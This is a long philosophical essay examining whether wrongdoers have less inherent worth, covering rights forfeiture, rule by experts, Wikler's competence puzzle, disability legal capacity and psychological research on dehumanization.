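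Steinhoff might say that this is his own view in different words, since a man whom we should always save last surely counts for less. But if Hitler and Schweitzer had landed beside our boat as babies, and we knew that neither would go on to do anything very good or very bad, we would have no reason to prefer one to the other. Anything the adult Hitler lacks is therefore due to his conduct. Inherent worth doesn't depend on conduct, so an egalitarian can say that Steinhoff has found an enormous difference in merit. Steinhoff could answer that nobody has any unearned worth, but the lifeboat case doesn't show that.

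Egalitarians who give this reply must admit that merit can sometimes decide who lives. Vlastos pointed out that we don't look into a drowning stranger's character before helping him. Lifeboat crews and hospitals have good reason to follow the same rule, because they would judge character hastily and badly. That reason doesn't apply when we already know the characters of the people drowning. An egalitarian who lets merit break the tie between Hitler and Schweitzer should also explain whether merit favours an honest man over a petty thief, and if not, why not.

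Hitler's duties to his victims might also explain the choice. Rettig, in *Let's forget about forfeiture* (2024), quotes Victor Tadros's view that offenders have obligations because of the harm they did, mainly to their victims and derivatively to other people. If Hitler were drowning beside a survivor of Auschwitz, he ought to give up the only place in the boat, and a rescuer who tossed a coin would give him a chance to escape that duty at the survivor's expense. This doesn't imply that Hitler is worth less, since owing something to another person doesn't make someone worth less than that person. But the explanation fits Schweitzer less well, because he was not one of Hitler's victims and Hitler would have only a derivative obligation to him.

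Steinhoff considers whether Hitler has forfeited his right to life, and so has no claim to set against Schweitzer's. He calls this a fair point but denies that Waldron can use it, because Waldron bases equal rights on equal worth. He then changes the story to exclude forfeiture as the explanation. Schweitzer has announced that he waives his right to life in such circumstances and won't object if an egalitarian tosses a coin and lets him drown. Neither man now has a right to life, yet it seems even clearer that we should save Schweitzer. Steinhoff concludes that only unequal worth can explain this.

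The new version is good evidence that rights are not the whole explanation, but it makes Schweitzer even more deserving than before. Steinhoff says that a man willing to die for other people's freedom of conscience is "particularly worthy of being saved", which praises his conduct. A better test would remove Schweitzer's right without improving his character. For example, he might have signed that right away as a student to settle a foolish bet. We would still save him, but his years at the hospital could be the reason.

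### How a wrongdoer might forfeit rights

Philosophers have developed the idea of forfeiture mainly to justify punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) asks what could entitle a state to intentionally impose burdens on its citizens. Locking up an innocent woman for five years would violate her rights, but forfeiture theorists say a thief has lost the right that protects the innocent woman.

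Christopher Morris's *Punishment and Loss of Moral Standing* (1991) connects this loss to a theory of where rights come from. As Brian Rosebury explains in *The Theory of the Offender's Forfeited Right* (2015), Morris regards justice as a convention that benefits everyone who takes part, and holds that only people willing to comply with it can claim its protection. Those who comply have full moral standing, meaning others must consider them in matters of both justice and benevolence. Those who refuse may keep only partial standing, meaning others should be benevolent towards them but do not owe them justice.

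Morris compares the loss of standing to exile. In 1958 the United States Supreme Court rejected the removal of citizenship as a punishment, and Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that the expatriate "has lost the right to have rights". Morris says that, allowing for the rhetoric, wrongdoing has this consequence on his account, and that the loss of standing may be partial or complete. People without full standing can still have some indirect protection. If Albert promises Beatrice not to hurt Carl, he owes it to Beatrice to leave Carl alone. If Carl has no standing at all, his position is much like that of a painting that a vandal may not slash because it belongs to somebody, and it is hard to see how this differs from having no worth. Morris notes that utilitarians cannot accept a complete loss of standing for any being that can feel.

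A partial loss is easier to believe, though Rosebury asks how we can reconcile hard treatment with the benevolence we still owe the offender. Morris can reply that forfeiture was only part of his justification for punishment, so whoever punishes also needs a good purpose.

Christopher Heath Wellman set out a bolder theory in a 2012 article. In an example that Rosebury quotes, Criminal punches Victim in the face and runs off with her briefcase while Bystander is eating lunch. Before the attack, Victim owed Criminal the same restraint that she owed Bystander. Afterwards, Victim or the authorities may treat Criminal more harshly because, Wellman argues, Criminal has forfeited her rights against such treatment. Dolinko explains, in a review of Wellman's 2017 book *Rights Forfeiture and Punishment*, that Wellman doesn't think deterrence or any other purpose can make punishment permissible, because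 a good aim does not justify every method of pursuing it. Wellman thinks forfeiture is enough to make punishment permissible, though a state also needs very important reasons for punishing people.

Rosebury objects that the example may only describe what needs explaining. If I start earning more than a certain amount, the government may tax me. Saying that I have "forfeited" a right to keep all my income would not explain why the tax is fair. Kaufman, in *The Rights-Forfeiture Theory of Punishment* (2023), similarly complains that forfeiture restates the claim that punishment is permissible. According to Dolinko, Wellman admits that he can't add to earlier explanations of why wrongdoers lose their rights, and treats the claim that they do as a starting point with strong intuitive appeal.

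Rettig thinks we can do without forfeiture. He proposes that each of us has a right not to suffer hard treatment *unless* we do certain things, such as murder an innocent person. On this account, the law can imprison a murderer without assuming that his moral status has fallen, because his right was the same as everyone else's and never covered murderers. Rosebury had already objected that redefining rights this way fits the right to the punishment, when the right should determine which punishments are permissible. This is a good objection if we have no independent reason for the exception, but it would apply equally to a forfeiture theorist who couldn't say why the wrongdoer loses the right.

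### Which rights, for how long, and who may act

A forfeiture theorist has to specify which rights a wrongdoer loses. If he loses the right he violated, then a torturer loses the right not to be tortured, which hardly anyone believes. Wellman replies that offenders need not lose the same right, and that their loss must be proportionate to the wrong. This avoids barbaric punishments but doesn't determine which rights the torturer has lost. The German philosopher J. G. Fichte, whom Rosebury also discusses, held that anyone who breaks any part of the civil contract becomes an outlaw with no rights. In Fichte's theory, citizens agree in advance to accept punishment as a way of regaining their rights, so forfeiture doesn't justify punishing them.

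Losing even one right without limit has alarming consequences. Kaufman asks why, if offenders have forfeited their rights, a state may not harvest their organs to save lives, or throw them to the lions if the people want it. Dolinko describes a similar problem that Wellman raises. Butch is a thug who enjoys cutting the throats of random people, and one of his victims happens to be a killer who has forfeited her right to life through atrocious crimes. If she no longer has that right at all, Butch has not violated it. Wellman finds this unacceptable and suggests that wrongdoers forfeit only their rights against punishment, not their rights against harm in general.

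If, as Wellman suggests, Hitler has lost only his right against punishment, his forfeiture doesn't explain why we may leave him in the water in the lifeboat case, because Steinhoff is correct that the rescuer isn't punishing him. An egalitarian who accepts Wellman's suggestion would have to rely on desert or on Hitler's debts.

The loss of rights is usually temporary. An attacker regains his right against defensive force as soon as he stops being a threat. Bell, in *Rights Reclamation*, imagines that Theo kidnaps Helen and holds her in his basement for a month. If twenty years in prison is a proportionate punishment, Theo regains his rights once he has served it. Bell argues that an offender can also recover some or all of these rights by compensating the victim with real remorse. He finds it plausible that a few people, such as those who take part in genocide, lose their rights permanently.

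Rights can come and go in this way, but it would be strange if inherent worth did. Theo would have to be worth less than other people for twenty years and then become their equal on the morning of his release. If his worth returned only when he repented, he could leave prison unrepentant with all his rights but less worth, so losing rights and losing worth would still be different things.

Theorists of forfeiture also disagree, as Aquinas and Locke did, about who may act against a wrongdoer. Wellman, like Locke, holds that anyone may punish a wrongdoer, though he argues on other grounds that vigilantes act wrongly in legitimate states. He accepts that someone who punishes a wrongdoer purely for sadistic pleasure acts permissibly, although we may despise her for it. Dolinko objects that if the wrongdoer has no rights against her, it seems nobody may stop her. *The Unilateral Authority Theory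 of Punishment* gives the victim a special position. It holds that a wrongdoer who disregards someone's authority frees that person from having to respect his in return, so the two no longer have to negotiate over how they treat each other. This explains why the victim may act, but a theory of state punishment must also explain why a judge may act in the victim's place.

### Losing the standing to complain

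Rosebury suggests that forfeiture seems obvious to many people because they imagine arguing with the offender. A torturer who protests against being tortured appeals to a rule he has broken, so he contradicts himself unless he can claim some special exemption. In this sense he has forfeited his right to complain.

It doesn't follow that anyone may torture him. His inconsistency prevents him from appealing to the rule against cruelty, but everyone else can still appeal to it on his behalf. Rosebury cites the philosopher W. D. Ross, who pointed out that our duty to tell someone the truth doesn't seem to end just because he has lied to us. Courts also punish violent criminals for their violence, not for contradicting themselves, so the punishment has no intelligible connection to the right they are supposed to have lost.

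This argument seems correct, and it applies to worth too. Hitler could not consistently demand that others respect his life, but that doesn't make his life worthless. However, losing the standing to complain may matter more in the lifeboat case than in punishment. Someone who punishes needs a positive reason for causing harm, and the offender's inability to object doesn't provide one. The rescuer already has an excellent reason to pull Schweitzer out of the water. One apparent obstacle was that Hitler could fairly object to being denied an equal chance. If he can't, that obstacle disappears, whatever the two men are worth. By Rosebury's own reasoning, someone else could still object on his behalf, so the rescuer would probably also have to appeal to desert.

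### Losing rights and losing worth

A wrongdoer might lose one right, every right or all inherent worth. These losses have different consequences for how others may treat him.

| What he loses | What counts against hurting him for fun? | Is there a reason, for his sake, to save him if nobody else needs help? |
|---|---|---|
| One right, such as the right not to go to prison for a fixed term | His other rights, and his suffering | Yes |
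| Every right | His suffering | Yes |
| All inherent worth | Only the interests of other people | No |

The middle row describes Steinhoff's cat, which he thinks has worth but no rights. It could also describe Fichte's outlaw. Most people would put no human there because, as Miller observes in *Are Human Rights Conditional?* (2012), we usually think everyone has human rights unconditionally.

If Hitler were in agony and we had morphine that no one else needed, someone who thought Hitler had lost every right could still say that we should give him some for his own sake. Someone who thought he had lost all inherent worth would need a reason that concerned other people. So an argument that a criminal has lost even all his rights doesn't show that he has stopped mattering. That would require an argument that his suffering no longer counts, and forfeiture theories of punishment don't need one.

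### Evildoers who are beyond reform

*Irredeemable Evildoers as Post-Persons*, published online in *Philosophy & Social Criticism* in March 2026, argues that some of the worst wrongdoers are no longer persons on certain normative accounts of personhood. In the paper, "post-person" means a human being who used to be a person. Philosophers ordinarily apply the word in this sense to people who have suffered an injury or illness. Agar, by contrast, used it for a being with higher moral status than ordinary persons.

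Bell discusses Ricky Ray Rector, a murderer who may have become a post-person in the ordinary way. Rector killed a man in a restaurant, shot a police officer, and then shot himself in the head, destroying his frontal lobe. When guards in Arkansas led him to his execution, he asked them to save his dessert for later. Bell calls the execution a miscarriage of justice, partly because Rector may have had too little psychological connection with the man who committed the crimes to be punished for them.

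If irredeemable evildoers can no longer understand or respond to moral reasons, we have less ground for blaming them, although we may still have to lock them up to protect others. If they can respond to moral reasons but refuse to, they still seem to be persons. Losing personhood also doesn't imply losing all worth. A man with advanced dementia may no longer be a person in the philosophical sense, but few of us think we owe him nothing.

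The article's conclusion depends on the accounts of personhood it uses, and an egalitarian could treat the conclusion as a reason to reject those accounts. Someone who organises a genocide makes long-term plans, expects his allies to keep their promises, and hides his crimes from people who would condemn them. He appears to have the capacities of a person and to use them for terrible ends.

Some philosophers who write about forgiveness hold that a person keeps his value whatever he does. Wolfendale's *The Hardened Heart* (2005) discusses Margaret Holmgren's view that victims may always forgive once they have recovered their self-esteem and worked through their anger, though they never have to. Holmgren's reason is the Kantian one that a wrongdoer keeps the intrinsic worth of a person. Forgiving him means no longer regarding him as permanently outside the moral community. It does not mean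 excusing what he did, sparing him punishment or being reconciled with him.

The claim that wrongdoers keep their moral worth is hard to accept when someone has planned an atrocity and still approves of it. The philosopher Trudy Govier points out that it is hard to separate such a person from his acts, and a torturer's victim may know nothing else about the torturer. Wolfendale answers that Kant asks us only to respect the torturer's capacity for moral agency, which bad people also have, and not to believe that he is good underneath. She admits that a victim may not find this reason enough to forgive him.

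Wolfendale thinks that calling someone unforgivable denies that he could ever change, which is hard to combine with blaming him. As Holmgren argues, if an offender is identical with his present attitudes, he can't choose to hold them or give them up. Wolfendale also likens the unforgiving victim's outlook to that of a Nazi doctor who compared Jews to a gangrenous appendix. Both take one fact about a person to fix his worth for ever. She accepts that the victim has far better grounds, because the wrongdoer chose his act, but says the two beliefs have the same content.

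The difference in grounds matters more than Wolfendale allows. A jailer and a kidnapper both keep someone in a locked room, but we judge them differently because of their reasons. Her point about change is more convincing, since it is hard to see how anyone could know that a person is beyond reform. She suggests that a Kantian could ask how we can judge a stranger's moral state when we have trouble judging our own. Even a man who dies unrepentant may have been able to change, and a state that executes people because it considers them irredeemable removes any chance for them to show that they can reform.

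But our ignorance doesn't prove that everyone can change. Suppose we knew that a prisoner would never feel remorse. We would have good reason not to release him or trust him. Yet he would be as thirsty as anyone else on a hot day, and his inability to repent would not make his thirst matter any less to him. This counts heavily against the claim that he has no worth, but less against Steinhoff's claim that he has less worth, because Steinhoff can agree that the guards should give him water and still favor saving Schweitzer first.

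## Whether lower worth would permit coercion, 1979 to 2026

Suppose Steinhoff is right that some people are worth less than others. Those who ranked people in the past often went straight from the ranking to slavery, conquest or sterilization, as if the ranking were all the permission they needed. Their reasoning usually combines four claims:

1. This man is worth less than other people.
2. His interests therefore weigh less.
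3. His rights are therefore weaker.
4. We may therefore coerce him.

Each "therefore" needs another premise. The second claim follows from the first only if a person's worth determines how much his gains and losses count. *Two Concepts of Basic Equality* (Kirby 2017) distinguishes the value of a person, which resembles the value of a sacred object, from the weight of that person's well-being. In the early Christian thought Kirby describes, all souls had equal value, but people's well-being on earth mattered much less. If a person's value need not determine the weight of his well-being, someone could believe that a saint is more valuable than a pickpocket, and also that a broken wrist is equally bad for both and calls for the same pain relief.

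The third claim follows from the second only if a right is no stronger than the interest it protects, and many rights are stronger than that. For example, a healthy man has the right to refuse to give a pint of blood, even if he would hardly miss it and a patient may die without it.

Even if a person's lower worth gave him weaker rights, coercing him would still require a sufficient reason. Suppose an ordinary man may be locked up only if this prevents at least ten times as much harm as it does to him, and a man of lower worth only if it prevents at least five times as much. If confinement would do either man 20 units of harm, it must prevent at least 200 units to justify confining the first and 100 to justify confining the second. If neither man threatens anyone, there is no harm to prevent and both stay free. Even when confinement would prevent enough harm, we still need to establish who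 may impose it, because a good reason for someone to lock a man up doesn't entitle everyone to do it.

### Worth and authority

Kirby's main distinction is between equal worth and equal authority, meaning the right to rule. Someone has authority over me if his decision that I should do something gives me a decisive reason to do it. That authority is *fundamental* if it doesn't come from my consent or from any earlier exercise of authority between us. On what Kirby calls the liberal conception of equal authority, each person has fundamental authority over themselves and nobody else. On the democratic conception, everyone has an equal right to rule over everyone, which gives little protection to people who are always outvoted.

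People can have equal worth without equal authority. A lord might believe that he and his serfs have equal worth before God but that he has authority over them. A government of benevolent planners could give every citizen's happiness the same weight while letting none of them choose their own job.

People could also have equal authority without having equal worth. Someone who thinks his neighbours matter half as much as he does can consistently accept that none of them was born his subject. Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist of Locke's time, wrote that "a natural ability to rule by no means gives anyone sovereignty", even over people whose character suits them to servitude. He added that one may not force something on a man just because it would be useful to him.

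Kirby also argues that a political theory can't start from both kinds of equality. If the state exists to make people's lives go well, and each life counts equally, then whoever is best at making lives go well seems to have the best claim to rule. Such a theory can avoid that result only by treating control over one's own life as the greatest good, which few people believe it is.

A defender of equal worth could reply that rulers whom nobody can remove tend to rule in their own interest, as Mill observed of dominant classes. This is an excellent reason not to trust anyone with such power, but it would not apply to a trustworthy ruler. If we start from equal authority, we keep our authority over ourselves however good the ruler is, even if we live worse lives because of it. It is hard to explain where this authority comes from. Pufendorf and Locke appealed to God's will and Kant to the nature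 of reason, and Kirby thinks their modern successors have struggled to find a replacement.

### Knowing best and being the boss

Those who ranked people often claimed that the higher ones were wiser and should therefore rule. The American philosopher David Estlund calls this the expert/boss fallacy. He replies to a person who claims power because he knows what the law should be, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Democratic Authority* (2007), Estlund concedes that it would be stupid to settle a life-and-death medical question by a vote. But a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most of us have never consented to be ruled by anyone.

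According to the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Estlund finds three claims in most arguments for epistocracy, or rule by the wise: some political questions have correct answers, some citizens know those answers better than others, and their knowledge justifies giving those citizens authority over the rest. Estlund accepts the first two claims but rejects the third.

He tests the third in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan about whether economists should have more say than other voters. If whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws, we could settle whether Catholics may rule everyone else just by finding out whether Catholicism is true. If the Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether it is. The argument is no better with economists in place of Catholics.

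In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund says that the question "What makes you boss?" sometimes has a satisfactory answer, so some people may rightly be in charge. In his view, expertise can justify power only if people with a wide range of reasonable outlooks could accept the claim to expertise. For example, an atheist can reasonably doubt that the pope knows God's will, even if the pope does know it. Estlund gives no weight to objections from people who believe that their own race has a right to rule others.

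A critic may ask who decides which outlooks are reasonable. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) argues that Estlund's reply does not block every case for rule by the wise. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses another answer, from the philosopher Jason Brennan. He thinks we can take the vote away from uninformed and irrational people without assuming that experts are entitled to rule, because voters exercise power over others and, in his view, incompetent people have no right to that power. This is a fair challenge to the idea that everyone is entitled to vote. But the people who lost the vote would still have to obey laws made by others, so they could ask Estlund's question of whoever remained in charge.

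*Authority and Expertise* gives a reason against rule by experts that doesn't depend on what reasonable people could accept. Obeying an expert helps me only if I can recognise the expert and understand his instructions more reliably than I could work out what to do myself. Where citizens hold many different outlooks, they may have no reason to obey any expert, or may have reason to obey different ones. If so, nobody has the general authority that a government claims.

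Worth is an even poorer qualification for ruling than knowledge, which at least helps someone govern well. If worth depends on the capacity for love, a woman with an extraordinary capacity for love might matter more than her neighbours and still be bad at managing budgets and drainage.

### If someone counted for nothing

If B had no worth at all, nothing about him would count for or against hurting him. A pebble's lack of moral worth, for example, is no reason to smash it. Anyone who wanted to confine B would need some other reason, and would have to weigh it against the duties they still owed to his family and to anyone else who would suffer.

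A person's having zero worth also wouldn't determine who may act against them. Driftwood has no claims on anybody, but I may not enter my neighbour's garden and burn the driftwood he keeps there. Aquinas compared grave sinners to beasts but still allowed only a public authority to execute them.

Lower worth would not give B a duty to obey either. Estlund uses "authority" for the power to make people morally obliged to do something by commanding it, and "legitimacy" for the moral permission to issue commands and enforce them. If B counted for nothing, one objection to using force on him would disappear. That bears on legitimacy, but it would not give anyone authority over him, and it is hard to see why he should obey people who believe they owe him nothing.

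Those who classify people as worthless must also allow that they may be mistaken. Suppose that locking B up would spare his neighbours 5 units of harm and cause him 1,000. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that B's interests have a weight of 1, his expected loss counts for 10 units, twice his neighbours' gain.

These protections fail if B has no family and the officials feel certain of their judgment. The zero-worth view removes most of the reasons against coercing B, though it doesn't give anyone a reason to do so. People who want his land or labour will easily find a purpose for coercing him.

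### Coercing equals

We also coerce people we regard as our equals, and often think we are right to. If a man sleepwalks towards his wife with an axe, she may knock him down, although he has done nothing wrong and she needn't think his life matters less than hers. Health officials may isolate a traveller who has a deadly infection, whatever her character. Doctors may hold down a delirious patient who is tearing out his drip, and nobody infers that he has lost his moral standing.

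Taxation is a useful example because it applies to nearly everyone. Estlund imagines a law that taxes him more than is just but leaves him enough for a decent life. In his example, citizens debated the law openly and heard his objections. He thinks he still has to pay, and that the state may enforce the law, because it was made by a fair procedure with some tendency to reach good decisions. He compares the law to a jury's verdict, which binds the jailer even when the jury is wrong. A coin toss would also be fair, but we wouldn't think its result had the same force. On this account, the state may collect the money even though the taxpayer is everyone's equal and is right about the tax.

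In all these cases, the reason for using force also limits it. The wife must stop hitting her husband once he has dropped the axe, and the officials must release the traveller once she is no longer infectious. Low worth sets no such limit, because a man whom others consider inferior will still be inferior in their eyes tomorrow. Low worth also doesn't help justify the force, since being a swindler is no reason to quarantine someone who isn't infectious.

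One possible test for any coercive rule is whether we would apply it to someone we admired who was in the same condition. Compulsory quarantine passes this test, but the sterilization that the Supreme Court allowed in *Buck v. Bell* fails it, because Holmes would not have recommended sterilizing the children of generals if they had cost the state money.

### Wikler's puzzle

The delirious judge will recover, but some people have lasting difficulty with decisions, and the law has often allowed others to decide for them. In 1979 the American philosopher Daniel Wikler raised a puzzle about this. Suppose people of average intelligence may overrule someone with a mild intellectual disability, for his own good, because they judge better than he does. Then it seems that gifted people may overrule people of average intelligence for the same reason. Lincoln had used the same reasoning against the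 slaveholder who appealed to his superior intellect to justify slavery.

Wikler answered that any given task requires a certain level of intelligence, and that intelligence beyond that level doesn't make anyone more competent at it, as Cofnas (2020) explains in *Coercive paternalism and the intelligence continuum*. A weightlifter is no better at putting a small suitcase on a luggage rack than anyone else who can lift it. Wikler thought people of normal intelligence could perform all the tasks modern society sets its citizens. He concluded that they are as competent to run their own lives as the gifted are, and that the gifted may not overrule them. Joel Feinberg adopted this answer in 1986.

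Cofnas objects that running a life is unlike lifting a suitcase, because greater intelligence helps even within the normal range. Understanding a loan agreement or the evidence about a diet takes much the same reasoning as an intelligence test, and people with higher scores do better at it. He concludes that coercion may sometimes be appropriate to stop less intelligent people from harming themselves. The philosopher Sarah Conly, who also defends coercion for people's own good, had denied that it implies ranking people this way. She argued that nearly everyone shares the same biases, so a law against cigarettes protects more intelligent people as well as less intelligent ones.

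Cofnas is probably right that competence continues to vary above the line, but this doesn't show that anyone should have power over anyone else. Test scores predict how groups do on average, and many people with low scores manage their money sensibly. Being overruled also harms people. Suppose, using invented figures, that a serious mistake does a person 100 units of harm and being overruled does 15. Ann makes a serious mistake in 40 per cent of her decisions, Ben in 10 per cent and Cora in 2 per cent. If Ben decides for Ann, he prevents 30 units of harm per decision on average, for a net gain of 15. If Cora decides for Ben, she prevents 8 units but causes 15, so she should let him decide for himself.

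This calculation solves the puzzle without a threshold, but only when the stakes are small. If a mistake means a loss of 300 units, Cora saves Ben 24, which leaves him 9 better off overall. Someone who wants to protect Ben from Cora in every case needs a reason that doesn't depend on adding up gains and losses.

Equal authority could provide one. If Ben has authority over his own life, Cora doesn't gain it by having better judgment. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, suggests that we may interfere only when someone falls below some level of competence and interference would prevent sufficiently serious errors. Above that level, being more competent than someone doesn't justify interfering with them. This is again a threshold, but it now marks who can exercise authority over a life rather than who will make the best decisions. A person who understands that a choice is hers and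 what it will roughly lead to can exercise that authority, even if she chooses badly.

But where this threshold falls partly depends on other people. In a later essay quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Future Incompetence*, Wikler observes that people with mild disabilities may manage well on certain farms and become incompetent when they move to a city. The majority "arranges society to suit themselves", and then takes away the rights of those who can't cope. Wikler says that people with greatly enhanced intelligence could one day do the same to the rest of us, for our own good. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* discusses a similar worry, that such beings might introduce political systems too complex for us to take part in, just as ours are too complex for children.

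*Protecting Civil Liberties in a Cognitively Enhanced Future* replies that classical liberalism permits the competent to restrict the incompetent, but doesn't permit the enhanced to restrict the normal. This protects ordinary people only while they remain competent. If the enhanced rebuilt the world so that buying food required advanced mathematics, ordinary people would become incompetent, and we would need to object to the rebuilding itself. We could say that those who make a task harder than it needs to be owe help to the people who can no longer do it, and may not use that incompetence as an excuse to govern them. But then people with intellectual disabilities can make the same claim against us now.

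A person may also be competent to make some decisions and not others, as *A Millian Case for Censoring Vaccine Misinformation* notes. A woman who can't manage an inheritance may still know where she wants to live. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people*, whose title uses the older term, criticises the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing, and argues that limited guardianship gives people more freedom while keeping the protection they need.

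### Equal legal capacity

The United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006, and more than 190 states and other parties have joined it. Article 12 requires them to recognise that disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity is the standing to hold and exercise rights, for example by signing a lease, marrying or refusing an operation. It differs from mental capacity, which is a person's ability to make decisions. Governments must also provide the support people need to use their legal capacity, with safeguards to ensure that others respect their "rights, will and preferences".

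In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention said in its interpretation, General Comment No. 1, that poor decision-making ability never justifies taking away a person's legal capacity. It told governments to replace guardianship, in which somebody else decides, with supported decision-making, in which helpers explain the options and the person chooses. If nobody can discover what a person wants even after great effort, it said, others should act on the best interpretation of his will and preferences rather than on their own view of his best interests. The committee also opposes psychiatric detention and treatment without consent, even for people doctors consider dangerous to themselves or others.

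This is a claim about equal authority. The committee would object to guardianship even if the guardian cared about his ward's happiness as much as his own. The convention also treats a lack of support as part of what prevents people from deciding for themselves, which is similar to Wikler's observation about farms and cities.

Many psychiatrists and lawyers think the committee has gone too far. Suppose a man in a psychotic episode refuses insulin because he believes it is poison. His preference is clear, but it depends on a false belief caused by his illness, and before the episode he wanted to live. He may die if his helpers follow his preference, but following his earlier will means treating him by force, even if they call it support. In the same year as the committee's comment, another UN body, the Human Rights Committee, accepted that states may detain people with psychosocial disabilities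 as a last resort, to protect them or others from serious harm.

John Dawson and George Szmukler had proposed a compromise in 2006, which was to replace separate laws for psychiatric patients with one law for anybody who can't make a particular decision, whatever the cause. The same rule would then cover the delirious judge and the man who refuses insulin, so the proposal passes the test of treating people we admire in the same way. The disability committee rejects tests of mental capacity because it thinks they single out disabled people in practice and can't measure what goes on in a mind. Both complaints are serious, but if nobody may ever override a refusal, doctors would have to let the man die of a mistake he would recognise within a week.

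Countries' laws still differed in 2026. Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019 largely abolished guardianship for disabled adults. Spain replaced it in 2021 with a system of support, though courts may still appoint a representative in exceptional cases. When Australia and Canada ratified the convention, they declared that they understood it to allow others to make some decisions for disabled people. In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 2025 tightened the conditions for detaining patients but kept compulsory treatment. The committee's comments don't bind governments, and most countries that have joined the convention still allow some guardianship and some involuntary treatment.

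Neither side of this dispute relies on unequal worth. Those who would treat the man by force think his life is too important to lose over a delusion, while the committee thinks that respecting his worth means not letting others take his decisions away.

### Dehumanization and support for harm

Because an invalid argument can still persuade people, psychologists have asked whether those who regard some groups as less human are more willing to accept those groups' suffering.

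In *The Ascent of Man* (2015), Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues showed people a picture of human evolution, with five silhouettes running from an ape-like ancestor to a modern human. Participants used a slider, scored from 0 to 100, to rate how "evolved" they considered the average member of each group. The researchers recruited 201 Americans online for the first study and analysed 172, leaving out participants of Asian, Latino or Middle Eastern background because the groups being rated included people of those backgrounds. On average, participants rated Europeans and Japanese people about as highly as Americans. They rated South Koreans, Chinese people and Mexican immigrants lower, Arabs 10.6 points below Americans, and Muslims 14.0 points below.

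The instructions told participants that some people seem "no different than lower animals", which might have encouraged low ratings. The researchers therefore gave the scale without instructions to another 96 Americans, who rated Americans at 91.0 and Muslims at 77.5, almost the same gap as before. The average for Muslims could hide large differences between participants, since it would also be 77.5 if four-fifths of them rated Muslims at 91 and the rest at 23.5. The ratings of Muslims varied almost twice as much as those of Americans, which suggests that the participants disagreed widely.

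A second study tested whether the ratings predicted how 130 participants would treat Arabs. They divided immigration visas among five regional and ethnic groups, read about police who arrested an Arab shoplifter and sent his white friend home, and split a 50-cent bonus between victims of the Boston Marathon bombing and civilian victims of American drone strikes. Those who rated Arabs lower gave them fewer visas, felt less anger and compassion over the arrest, and donated less to the drone victims. The first two results held even after the researchers accounted for how coldly the participants felt towards Arabs.

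Kteily and colleagues ran seven studies in three countries. They found that low ratings strongly predicted support for torture and violent retaliation after the Boston bombings and after two men murdered a British soldier in Woolwich, London. Kellogg Insight's *The Danger of Dehumanizing Others* also links low ratings to support for drone attacks, and quotes Kteily saying that such perceptions are "not limited to a fringe".

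Bruneau and Kteily (2017) found a similar pattern when they surveyed 521 Israelis and 354 Palestinians during the 2014 Gaza war. Each side rated the other extremely low, to a similar degree. On both sides, people who gave lower ratings were more hostile, even after the researchers controlled for political ideology. This suggests that the weaker party in a conflict can also see its enemies this way. In a doctoral thesis, Johnson (2023) examined several concerns about the scale and recommended continuing to use it.

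Rating a group low on humanity seems to be more than a way of expressing dislike. In *Denying humanity*, Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues scanned participants' brains while they rated ten groups, including Europeans, Muslims and rats. Brain activity when participants rated humanity differed from activity when they rated dislike and dissimilarity. This doesn't show that they believed the people they rated low were less than human.

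The psychologist Harriet Over questioned that interpretation in *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021). She pointed out that people also compare members of their own group to animals, sometimes affectionately, so an animal comparison needn't mean that the speaker denies someone's humanity. Propaganda against hated groups also accuses them of committing crimes, lying and conspiring, which only humans can do. Nazi propagandists, for example, called Jews vermin but also accused them of plotting. Kteily and Landry review the research and consider such challenges in *Dehumanization*. Over's objections weaken the claim that a low rating reflects a literal belief about someone's nature, but they don't affect the finding that people who give low ratings support harsher treatment.

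The scale also doesn't measure beliefs about worth. A participant who thinks a group's culture is backward may rate the group at 60 and still believe that its members' pain counts as much as anyone's, as Mill believed of the peoples he called barbarians. Another may rate murderers at 100 and want them to suffer because he thinks they have forfeited their rights.

Correlations also can't show what causes what. People who already want revenge may lower their ratings to excuse it. Fear of an attack might cause both the low ratings and the wish for revenge, and Kteily and colleagues did find that ratings fell immediately after real violence. Controlling for dislike rules it out as an explanation only to the extent that a single question about warmth can measure it. Kteily and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues that is better evidence of a cause. Participants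 gave stronger electric shocks to groups of students whom the experimenter had earlier described in dehumanizing terms, though this may have been partly because participants inferred that the experimenter despised those students.

Husi proposes that we could give up equal worth and keep everyone's basic rights. The proposal is consistent, but if talk of lesser people makes cruelty easier, people who came to believe in a ranking of human worth might stop respecting those rights. Those at the bottom would have good reason to worry about this, even if the philosophers who ranked them meant no harm.
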